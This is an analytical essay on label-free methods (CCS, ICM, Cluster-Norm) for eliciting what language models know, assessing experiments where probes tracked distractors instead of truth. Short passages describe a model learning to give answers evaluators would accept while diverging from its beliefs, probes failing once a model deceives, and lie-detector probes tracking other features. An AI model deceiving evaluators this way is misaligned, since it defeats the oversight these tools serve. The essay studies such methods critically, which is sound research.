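There are 16 ways to label these four statements. The first two contradict each other, as do the last two, which leaves four labellings. Two of those are hard to predict because they mix approval of honesty with approval of cheating, or the reverse. The other two are a labelling that favours honesty and correct code, and its opposite. Neither contains a contradiction, so logic can't decide between them. ICM chooses the one that favours honesty because it fits the model's existing concept of harm.

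No computer could score every labelling of a realistic set. One training set has 2,560 statements, and the number of possible labellings has 771 digits. ICM instead starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search continues. It can also return to earlier statements and correct their labels. When the search ends, researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

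Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on supplied labels:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were the correct answers in the first two tasks and individual annotators' judgements in the third. On the blog posts, ICM scored 79.7%, compared with 60% for the annotators.

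They also used ICM to help train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the comparison depends on that model's judgement.

Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models that learned from ICM's labels still did better than models that learned from these. The researchers suspect that this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes will tend to occur where the model's concept differs from the right one, rather than at random.

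In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability the model gives them. If a model gives the first answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.9 given the first, the pair has a joint probability of 0.45. Answers that support one another have a higher joint probability than answers that do not.

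Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of accuracy for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Among rules that favour sets of answers with a short description, the guarantee is strongest when coherence is measured with the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. ICM optimises a closely related score. On this account, the missing labels are already implicit in what the model learned from its training text. That would explain ICM's success, but it also means that coherence favours true answers only to the extent that the model's probabilities already do.

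### The three steps of the inference

Neither Burns and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues present their method as inference to the best explanation, so the comparison with van Fraassen is an interpretation of their work. Qiu and colleagues do draw a philosophical comparison, to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree.

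Both methods have the same three steps as IBE:

| Step | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling candidates | Everything that a linear probe can read from the activations for this set of questions | Every labelling that the model finds predictable |
| Ranking them | Lower loss is better | More predictability and fewer contradictions are better |
| Believing the winner | Researchers take the probe's answers to be what the model knows | Researchers train the model on the labels as if they were correct |

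In principle, ICM could consider any labelling, so its lot always includes the correct one. This helps little, because ICM has no chance of choosing a labelling that the model can't predict. It is more useful to count only the predictable labellings as the lot.

Van Fraassen's argument applies to any ranking, including one based on coherence rather than on how well each candidate explains the evidence. It may apply more strongly here than in science, because the CCS loss can be lower for a character's opinion than for the truth, for reasons unrelated to evidence.

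A probe's output of 0.97 measures only how the probe responds to a text, not the chance that the text is true. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to newer models such as Llama 3 and likewise warn that its scores are not probabilities in the usual sense.

A program can also select a feature that no researcher has thought of. Someone who finds that a probe answers most test questions correctly may infer that it detects truth, because that explains its accuracy better than luck does. This is an ordinary use of IBE, and the lot contains only the explanations the researcher thought of. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many probes meant to detect lies strongly track other things, such as whether a response follows instructions or how likely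 the model was to produce it. These properties were correlated with truth in the probes' training data. An unconceived alternative here can be a feature that the program has already found but people have misnamed.

### Ranking errors and missing candidates

In the example with the character's opinion, CCS makes a ranking error. A probe could have recovered the truth from the activations, but another feature had a lower loss. A better ranking rule could correct this error.

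No ranking rule can select the true candidate if it is missing from the set. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that CCS needs a direction that separates true texts from false ones. Such a direction exists only if the model can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it. If a question concerns an obscure event that the model's training text never mentioned, the model's activations may contain nothing about the answer, but CCS will still return the probe with the lowest loss.

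A model can also represent truth in a feature outside the lot. Roger suggests that the final layer of models like GPT-J, which predict one word at a time, may keep only what helps to predict the next word. Truth might then be readable from a middle layer but not from the last, so he recommends searching the middle layers.

Labels can help tell the two failures apart. If a labelled probe does well on questions that CCS gets wrong, a good direction was available and CCS ranked another above it. The gap between 83.7% for labelled probes and 71.2% for CCS suggests that many of CCS's failures were of this kind. If the labelled probe also does badly, the true candidate is probably missing, at least from what a linear probe can read at that layer.

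This test has two limits. A labelled probe may learn a property that merely coincides with the labels, such as what most people would say. The test also requires known answers, so researchers cannot use it on the questions that label-free methods are meant for, whose answers people do not know. For those questions, researchers need some other reason to think that the truth is in the lot.

### Burns's argument that few features resemble truth

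Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, has offered such a reason. His argument is roughly this:

1. Whether a text is true helps to predict what comes next, so capable models will represent truth, probably in a form that a simple probe can read.
2. Truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey, so a model will represent only a few truth-like features.
3. A program can find them all, for example by searching again and again while excluding the features it has already found.
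4. Truth will be among them, so researchers will need only a little more information to identify it.

Each yes/no fact can halve the list of candidate features, so three facts can single out one of eight candidates and ten can single out one of 1,024. Burns suggests getting one such fact from questions too hard for any person to answer. On these, a feature that tracks what people would say should be undecided, while one that tracks the model's own view could be confident.

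If the argument works, it supplies the premise that van Fraassen said IBE lacks, because it gives a reason, independent of the ranking, to think the truth is in the lot. Suppose a search finds four truth-like features, and there is a 0.9 chance that truth is one of them. Picking one at random gives a 0.225 chance of being right (0.9 × 0.25), and extra information could raise that to as much as 0.9. But only the claim that models represent truth in a readable form supports the 0.9. Having few candidates makes it easier to choose between them, and a short list can still omit truth.

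In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) similarly hope that if a search finds several salient concepts, one of them will be the right one.

The claim that models represent truth resembles the argument that evolution gave people a talent for true hypotheses. Training preserves whatever helps a model predict text, and people wrote most of that text, so representing what a person would say is at least as useful to the model as representing what is true. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a person would call true, and he expected a separate feature for actual truth to appear in models that know more than people do. If he was right, the feature for actual truth was missing from the candidates when he tested CCS. The probes could still do well, because people knew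 the answers to the test questions.

To test whether there are only a few candidates, Roger ran CCS 20 times on the same activations, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, so at least 20 directions were good candidates. Combinations of these directions often work too. Including or excluding each of the 20 directions gives about a million possible combinations, and researchers would need at least 20 yes/no facts to choose between them.

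This result is less damaging to Burns than it seems. Since all 20 probes were accurate, they must have given the same answer to most questions, and they may all have detected a single feature that the model spreads over many directions. They count as rivals here only if they give different answers to questions that people cannot check. Roger's test did not examine this, because it used questions with known answers.

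Farquhar and colleagues object more directly that a model may contain a great many truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Burns expected a model to represent a particular person's opinion only when the text calls for it. But even if he is right, his test with very hard questions would exclude only features that are undecided about them. It could miss a feature that is confident and consistent but wrong, such as one that represents what a brilliant but mistaken expert would say.

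## Tests in which the chosen feature was not truth

Farquhar and colleagues supported this objection with a proof about the CCS loss and with experiments on three language models, the newest from 2022. The proof applies to any model, and in 2026 other researchers found similar failures in newer models.

### Every yes/no feature can have zero loss

Take any yes/no property of the questions and call it h, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It could be whether the correct answer is "Yes", but it could also be whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Both terms of the loss are then zero:

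- Consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The probe's answer to each question is then h. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss, although only one set is entirely correct.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for probes with higher losses, using a slightly corrected loss. Reversing any probe's outputs on any set of questions leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss alone is no reason to prefer a probe's answers to any other set of answers.

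These proofs show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can compute every h or that CCS will find a probe that doesn't track truth. A linear probe can use only what is in the activations, and it would probably fail to count letters in questions it had not seen before. On a small set of training questions, though, this restriction excludes very little. With GPT-J's lists of 4,096 activations, a linear probe could normally reproduce almost any set of answers to about 2,000 questions.

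Besides the loss, Burns relied on the argument that models represent few truth-like features. The proofs do not refute that argument, but they make the case for CCS depend entirely on it. If CCS finds truth, it must be because truth happens to be prominent in the model's activations, and only experiments can show whether it is.

Choosing the probe with the lowest loss can mean choosing a useless one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ran CCS on newer models and found that some probes responded only to whether a text ended in "Yes" or "No". These probes had a loss of about 0.0001, while probes that tracked truth had a loss of about 0.01. The researchers avoided this problem by subtracting averages, as is usual, and discarding probes that gave nearly the same answer to every question.

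*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is guaranteed to produce a model that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct. The model might instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. These answers can match its beliefs throughout training and differ from them later, on questions the evaluators cannot check. The theorem does not cover CCS, because CCS uses activations, but CCS has a similar problem, since many different features satisfy its test equally well.

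### Planted words

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews. The two texts in each contrast pair contained the same review, followed in one by a statement that it was positive and in the other by a statement that it was negative. They added "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and compared them with two simpler label-free methods. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues had tried alongside CCS. The other sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters.

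All three methods usually classified the reviews correctly without the extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, no better than guessing. The two simpler methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their starting points.

A reader of a blog post that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote about the paper found this result puzzling. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same output and have a high loss. The discussion under the post supplied the answer, which is that the probe must detect a combination:

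| End of the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The two outputs for each pair add up to 1, so the loss is zero, and the averaged answer is 1 for every "Banana" pair and 0 for every "Shed" pair. Subtracting the averages does not remove this feature, because its average is the same among the "positive" texts as among the "negative" ones. The experiment therefore suggests that the model represents "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed" along a separate direction, though few people would have listed this among the features a language model might represent.

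### A character's opinion

Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The text introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose this opinion at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews themselves. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in two of the models. With the third, which had extra training in following instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar result.

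The probes may have detected what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation. In the text that agrees with Alice, the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, once as her opinion and once as the answer. A probe that only checked whether the two words match would give exactly the same results, so a researcher who labels the feature "Alice's belief" may have misnamed it.

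In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed. The two simpler methods stayed accurate throughout.

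This experiment is harder to interpret than the others because its contrast pairs end by stating which choice Alice says. A probe that predicts her wrong answer may therefore be tracking the truth about what she would say. The researchers counted the probe as mistaken because they wanted it to identify the topic of the text. People can easily disagree about which feature to call "truth", even when they know every fact about the example.

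Farquhar and colleagues also wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that tracked those beliefs. They found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought it likely that CCS can find the beliefs of other people, but the failure made them less confident. A bug, or a model too weak to represent the pattern, could also explain the failure.

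*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates what people of a past era believed from what they would have considered false. Its direction is nearly at right angles to that of a probe for truth, which suggests that a model can represent truth separately from at least one kind of belief it imitates. If so, the two are separate candidates, and a method could in principle pick out either. But the researchers needed labels to find both directions, and they warn that their truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

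### Maths problems and political statements

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1, a newer model, with distractions closer to those in real data. Besides CCS and PCA, they used a prompting method that repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels as examples. This method is similar to ICM but uses less compute, and its labels are about as accurate. They also included a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an easy task, hoping it would work on harder ones.

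Their first test used pairs of solutions to a maths problem, one correct and one incorrect. They gave one of the two, chosen at random, a distracting feature:

| Feature | What the researchers changed | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The text mentioned a professor who had reached the same answer | Over 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Under 5 points |
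| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Under 2 points |

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with opinions in the text they are given. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor did the most damage because agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately. If the only evidence that a feature is salient is that methods select it, then calling it salient does not explain why they select it. Researchers could predict which features will cause trouble if they had an independent measure of salience, such as how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for.

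The failure is also more understandable with the professor than with "Banana", because professors usually get school maths right. In most text, their answers are therefore evidence of the truth. The researchers broke that connection by choosing the professor's answer at random. A method that follows the professor would do reasonably well on ordinary questions and fail on those that experts get wrong, which are some of the questions people most want help with.

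The second test used real comments by politicians and others from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each comment had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

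A test with comments on news articles had a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except prompting produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. In these two tests, unlike the one with the professor, the distracting feature was already in the data.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct answers in the training data. CCS should perform poorly when all the training claims are false, because every "Yes" text is then false and every "No" text is true. Subtracting the two averages should therefore remove truth along with the final word, and truth would no longer be among the candidates. To the researchers' surprise, CCS and PCA did at least as well after training on only incorrect maths solutions as after training on a balanced set. Both did much worse after training on only correct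 solutions, as expected.

They were less successful at a task closer to practical use, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on comparing numbers, which reached 0.87 with the larger of two models and 0.67 with the smaller. People who want to catch rare misbehaviour will usually have data like this, with few or no examples of it.

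### Claims with no correct answer

In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with normative political claims, such as that the law should recognise a right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted scores near the extremes for the maths and in the middle for the politics, because they assumed the political claims have no objectively correct label. Philosophers who think such claims can be true would dispute the example. But it also represents factual questions that are too hard for the model, for which a middling score is clearly right.

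The researchers calculated how much of the overall variation in scores across the maths and political claims came from the maths. A good method would get close to 100%, because its scores would vary widely on maths and hardly at all on politics. If the scores had the same average and spread on both, the figure would be 50%. Every method that had no labels for the task got less than 60% on this measure, even though some were good at telling correct maths from incorrect.

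However, the figure can be low either because the scores on politics vary as much as those on maths or because the two groups have very different averages. For example, if both groups have the same spread but their averages are two standard deviations apart, the figure is only 25%. Both problems occurred. The CCS scores mainly separated maths from politics. In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the prompting method ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

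The CCS loss makes this worse by penalising indecision. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts in a political pair would be suitably undecided, but its loss on that pair would be 0.25, all from the confidence term. A probe that confidently marked liberal answers as true could have a loss close to zero. CCS therefore strongly favours the second probe, whether or not its confidence is warranted.

### Sorting the failures

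Only some of these failures are ranking errors. In the experiments with planted words and with Alice's stated opinion, a usable direction for the right answer was almost certainly available. Label-free methods classified the same reviews well when nothing was added to them, and within the larger groups for the planted feature, the activations still formed smaller groups according to the review. Farquhar and colleagues also report that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

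That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labelled probes were tested on the same examples used to train them. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit a set of answers partly by exploiting chance patterns. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that labelled probes fitted without any penalty on large weights rely heavily on such noise, along directions that the model does not use to produce its output. One sign of such noise is that its connection with the answers disappears on new texts. A labelled probe is therefore good evidence that truth was in the lot only if it succeeds on questions it was not trained on.

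A labelled probe may also fail even though the right direction exists. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is the same as the model's answer, so training a probe only on such cases cannot distinguish the two. If the model then starts to deceive, the probe may do worse than chance, which can make it look as if the truth is no longer in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes cases like this in which researchers recovered the truth by adding labelled examples of deception to the training data. The right direction was among the candidates, but the original training data could not separate it from the direction that tracked the model's answer.

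On the political statements, one method, which combined many unlabelled directions, followed factual correctness at least as closely as political leaning. This is the best evidence that information about factual correctness was available and that the other methods ranked something else above it. The maths problems that mention a professor are probably similar cases, since the same methods were more accurate when the text did not mention one.

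Normative claims are different. If the candidates are all the ways of labelling every claim true or false, none of them is right about claims that are neither. The best labelling is then the best of a bad lot, and a better ranking rule would not help. The lot is bad because people allowed only two labels. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe with labels, using 0.5 as the target for political claims, and it did well. The model could evidently distinguish these claims from the others, so adding a third label puts the right labelling among the candidates.

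Wen and colleagues made the clearest attempt to construct a missing candidate by designing a test that ICM could not pass. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct answer, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because it can find a concept of poetic quality only if the model already has it, and the model did not have this person's.

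Whether the right labelling was strictly missing from the lot depends on what one counts as the lot. The model can surely detect the word "sun", and enough labelled pairs could probably teach it the rule. But nothing in the model linked the word to being better, and a human judge could not have guessed the preference from the prompt either. So the test shows that ICM cannot discover a fact about someone's taste that is nowhere in the model, which is a much narrower limit than being unable to find truth.

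| Test | What the methods mostly followed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with planted words | "Banana" or "Shed" | Ranking error |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | Her opinion, or matching words | Ranking error |
| Maths with a professor's answer | The professor, some of the time | Probably a ranking error |
| Facts in political statements | Political leaning | Ranking error |
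| Normative political claims | The subject, or liberal views | Bad lot |
| Poems about the sun | Nothing in particular | Missing candidate |

One result from Farquhar and colleagues fits neither category neatly. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, label-free methods did poorly with an ordinary prompt but better with a longer one that included instructions to interpret each question literally and not to fall for myths. The researchers argue that a method that detected truth would not depend on such wording. But the model may evaluate whether an answer is true only when prompted to, and their plots of the activations showed clearer groups of true and false answers with the longer prompt. If so, truth was absent or nearly absent from the lot under the ordinary prompt, and the longer prompt added it.

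Wen and colleagues say that ICM deals with prominent but irrelevant features by requiring that the model can predict the labels from one another. This should exclude features like "Banana", which are unrelated to the model's concept of a correct answer. It is less clear that it excludes the opinions of a professor or a political party, because a model can predict those opinions from one another very well. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM itself, but in their tests a related method that uses less compute followed political leaning on the PolitiFact statements and labelled liberal answers as correct.

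*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also provides direct evidence that the coherence of a set of labels matters separately from its accuracy. It applied ICM to opinion surveys and compared the resulting labels with others that were equally accurate but less coherent. Models did about eight percentage points better with ICM's labels on two of the surveys. On one survey, the less coherent labels were no more useful than having no labels at all. Coherence is therefore helpful when the labels are mostly right, but the results also suggest that if ICM produces a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept, the model will learn that concept well too.

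### Rivals that nobody planted

In most of these tests, the researchers thought of a rival to truth, put it into the data or chose data that contained it, and checked whether the methods selected it. In Stanford's terms, such tests eliminate conceived alternatives. A method that passed every one would have resisted inserted words, expert opinions, odd punctuation and political leaning, but it might still fail on a feature that nobody has thought to test.

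Canavan and colleagues concede that real tasks could present challenges they did not foresee, and that their tests could therefore give people false confidence. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of questions that all happen to begin with "What" or "Why", a pattern that a researcher could easily miss. They add that researchers' descriptions of what they are looking for may be deeply confused, and that a method could pick up a feature based on that confusion.

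The experiments turned up some rivals that nobody had planted. In the test with computer commands, the label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length. CCS sorted the mixture of maths and politics claims by subject, though nobody had built the mixture to test for that. The combination of "positive" and "Banana" surprised at least one careful reader of the original result. Each is a small example of what Stanford describes, a serious competitor that fitted the evidence available to the method but that people noticed only afterwards.

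The researchers noticed most of these failures because they had labels, so they could see that the answers were wrong and then look for the reason. People want label-free methods for uses where nobody knows the right answers, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure there could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

Comparing several models may not reveal that a probe tracks something other than truth, because the models can share errors, much as scientists with the same training can. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes with labels on 15 models and checked how often the probes for two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, this happened for about 9% of false claims, compared with about 5% expected if errors were independent. Choosing models from different developers' families made little difference. On one set of questions, most of the shared errors with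 that type of probe involved both probes accepting a false claim and rejecting its true opposite. Checking for contradictions cannot detect such errors.

### Why the record is too short

These results don't yet support a version of Stanford's induction, which would conclude that the next label-free method will probably select something other than truth because earlier ones repeatedly have.

Stanford generalises from centuries of science, in which whole communities accepted a theory, relied on it for decades and then replaced it with one they had not imagined. There is no comparable series of accepted and later replaced label-free methods. Burns and colleagues published CCS in December 2022, and the newest test described here dates from November 2026. Farquhar and colleagues criticised CCS a year after it appeared, before researchers had come to accept that it finds truth.

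The failures are also closely related. CCS and PCA use the same contrast pairs, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two agree more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would. Several tests use the same few models and question sets. A dozen related failures are much weaker evidence than a dozen failures of unrelated methods, just as the theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann may count as only one case.

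These tests are also not a fair sample. Canavan and colleagues deliberately chose features known to cause trouble for language models, and Wen and colleagues built the poem test so that ICM would fail it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the share of such tests that a method fails does not show how often it would fail on ordinary questions. Ruhmkorff made the same complaint about a historian who studies only discarded theories.

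Most of the failures are also the wrong kind to support Stanford's argument, which concerns theories that nobody had thought of. In most of the tests, truth was in the lot but another feature ranked above it, which supports a worry about the ranking instead. Only the few rivals that surprised the researchers would count toward an induction about unconceived alternatives, and those concern how people interpreted a feature rather than whether the program could find it.

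Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for making AI systems safe, but only about 70% confident that the same was true of other label-free methods based on consistency. They listed some findings that would change their minds, including an objective way to tell whether a model's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered. They thought Burns and colleagues had given no evidence that the model's own knowledge was among them, because the probes might have found the knowledge of an imagined person who agrees with human raters on most of the test questions. This is van Fraassen's demand for a reason to trust the lot, and a longer list of failed tests would not meet it.

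A longer record may also be hard to obtain. It would require questions that nobody could answer when a method was applied to them but that people later settled another way, as astronomers did when they looked for Vulcan and found nothing.

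## Adding candidates, labels and prior knowledge

Researchers have tried to repair label-free methods without waiting for such a record. Most of these repairs change how a method ranks its candidates, so they can't help when none of the candidates is true.

### Keeping many candidates

CCS and PCA each choose one direction in the activations, so they miss truth if it is only the second or tenth most salient feature. Canavan and colleagues tried combining 128 or 256 directions into an ensemble, which scores each statement with a weighted sum of the directions' scores. They used either random directions or PCA components, taken in order from the direction in which the paired activations differ most.

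One method sets each direction's weight by its agreement with the ensemble. The program adds directions one at a time and uses each new one to label the training examples. If its labels match the ensemble's on more than half of the examples, it gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its labels. Without this step, directions that happened to point opposite ways would cancel out.

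Combining many weak probes works well if their mistakes are independent. If 101 such probes are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But probes that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent. Suppose political leaning varies three times as strongly in the activations as factual correctness does. A random direction will pick up both, but leaning will have the larger effect on about 80% of random directions. The ensemble will then mostly follow leaning, and reversing the directions that disagree with the ensemble will strengthen leaning further. Agreement among the directions shows only that they share a salient feature, which may not be truth.

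PCA components are less alike because each is at right angles to the others, so truth may have a large effect on some of them even if political leaning dominates the first. This may be why ensembles of PCA components were the only methods that did not follow political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but Canavan and colleagues found that these ensembles did not avoid the distracting feature in the comments on news articles. Nobody could have told which of the two results to trust without labels. The researchers also tried rescaling the directions so that none dominated the sum, but this lowered accuracy on the maths problems that mention a professor.

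An ensemble of directions does not add candidates to the lot. Each direction's score is a weighted sum of activations, and adding weighted sums produces another weighted sum, so every ensemble is equivalent to a single linear probe that CCS could already have chosen. Ensembling can still correct an error in how the existing candidates are ranked.

### Changing what a probe can read

To add candidates, researchers have to change the activations or the permitted answers. For example, they can allow a third label for claims that are neither true nor false, or read a different layer of the model, though they still have to choose the layer. Canavan and colleagues chose the one where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and they needed the correct answers to find it.

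Subtracting averages can remove truth from the candidates when nearly all the claims have the same answer, and balancing the training data could also restore it. Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier, then resampling the data until the guesses are balanced. They did not test this, and they warn that a salient feature could mislead the weak classifier.

Changing the prompt is harder to classify. Label-free methods did better on common misconceptions when a longer prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally, which might mean that truth was missing under the ordinary prompt. Walter Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, using a different model (Mistral-7B) and different claims:

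| Method | Ordinary prompt | Literal instructions | Literal instructions addressed to a professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so a good direction was probably available under the ordinary prompt too, and the instructions made it more salient. In this test, the longer prompts seem to have corrected a ranking error. That may not be true of the earlier test, which used a much larger model.

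### Labels from easy questions

People can often label easy questions even when they cannot label the hard ones they care about. Canavan and colleagues used true and false number comparisons as the easy questions and tried two ways of combining these labels with unlabelled data.

The first was to weight the directions in an ensemble by how well they separated true comparisons from false ones, measured as the chance that a direction would rank a random true comparison above a random false one. A direction that scored 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But if the other 255 directions in an ensemble of 256 all scored 0.5, together they would still have more than 80% of the weight.

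The second was to train one probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. This could help in the earlier example, where CCS chose a character's opinion over truth. The number comparisons do not mention the character, so a probe for the opinion can do no better on them than always giving 0.5, for a supervised loss of about 0.69. Suppose that a probe for truth has a supervised loss of 0.10, and that the two losses count equally:

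| What the probe tracks | CCS loss, hard questions | Supervised loss, easy questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.0250 | 0.10 | 0.1250 |
| The character's opinion | 0.0005 | 0.69 | 0.6905 |
| Truth on easy questions, the opinion on hard ones | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.1005 |

Adding the labels moves truth ahead of the character's opinion, but the probe in the last row ranks above both. A linear probe can behave this way if it adds the direction for truth to a stronger direction for the opinion. The opinion direction then dominates whenever the text mentions a character, and otherwise only the truth direction has any effect.

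Labels on easy questions also cannot rule out a feature that gives the right answers to those questions. One such feature is what most people believe, because people can label only questions whose answers they know. The labels are therefore least useful against one of the rivals that researchers worry about most.

The measured gains were unreliable. With the larger model and training sequences of computer commands that were almost all safe, the probe trained only on number comparisons did better than every other method, so combining these easy labels with unlabelled commands did worse than using the labels alone. On the mixture of maths and politics, an ensemble of PCA components weighted by the easy questions was still overconfident about politics and relatively poor at telling correct maths solutions from incorrect ones. In preliminary tests on maths problems with added distractions, a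 probe trained on several sets of easy statements performed about as well as one trained only on number comparisons.

### Removing distractors

Cluster-Norm, the method that Laurito and colleagues proposed, removes distracting features before the search begins. It changes the step in which CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts:

1. Average the two lists of activations in each contrast pair.
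2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar pairs.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Then rescale them to have the same spread.
4. Run CCS or PCA on the results.

Averaging each pair is meant to prevent the clustering program from grouping by truth. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out, while a word that appears in both remains.

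The planted words show why the third step helps. Ordinary subtraction leaves the combined feature that CCS had picked up intact, but subtraction within clusters removes it:

| End of the text | Feature | After ordinary subtraction | After subtraction within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

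True and false texts still differ after each cluster's average is subtracted, because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews. For example, a "positive" text that ends in "Banana" is true if its review is good and false if it is bad.

With Mistral-7B, the method recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Probe trained with labels |
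|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, the model's own answers were right only 59% of the time, so CCS with Cluster-Norm was much more accurate than asking the model. But Cluster-Norm hardly changed PCA's results in this test, and it made the probes worse with another model, Phi-2. The researchers could not test it on Alice's unstated dislike of companies, because ordinary CCS never learned to predict her view with Mistral-7B. They suspect that the feature was not salient in a model a tenth the size of the one Farquhar and colleagues had used.

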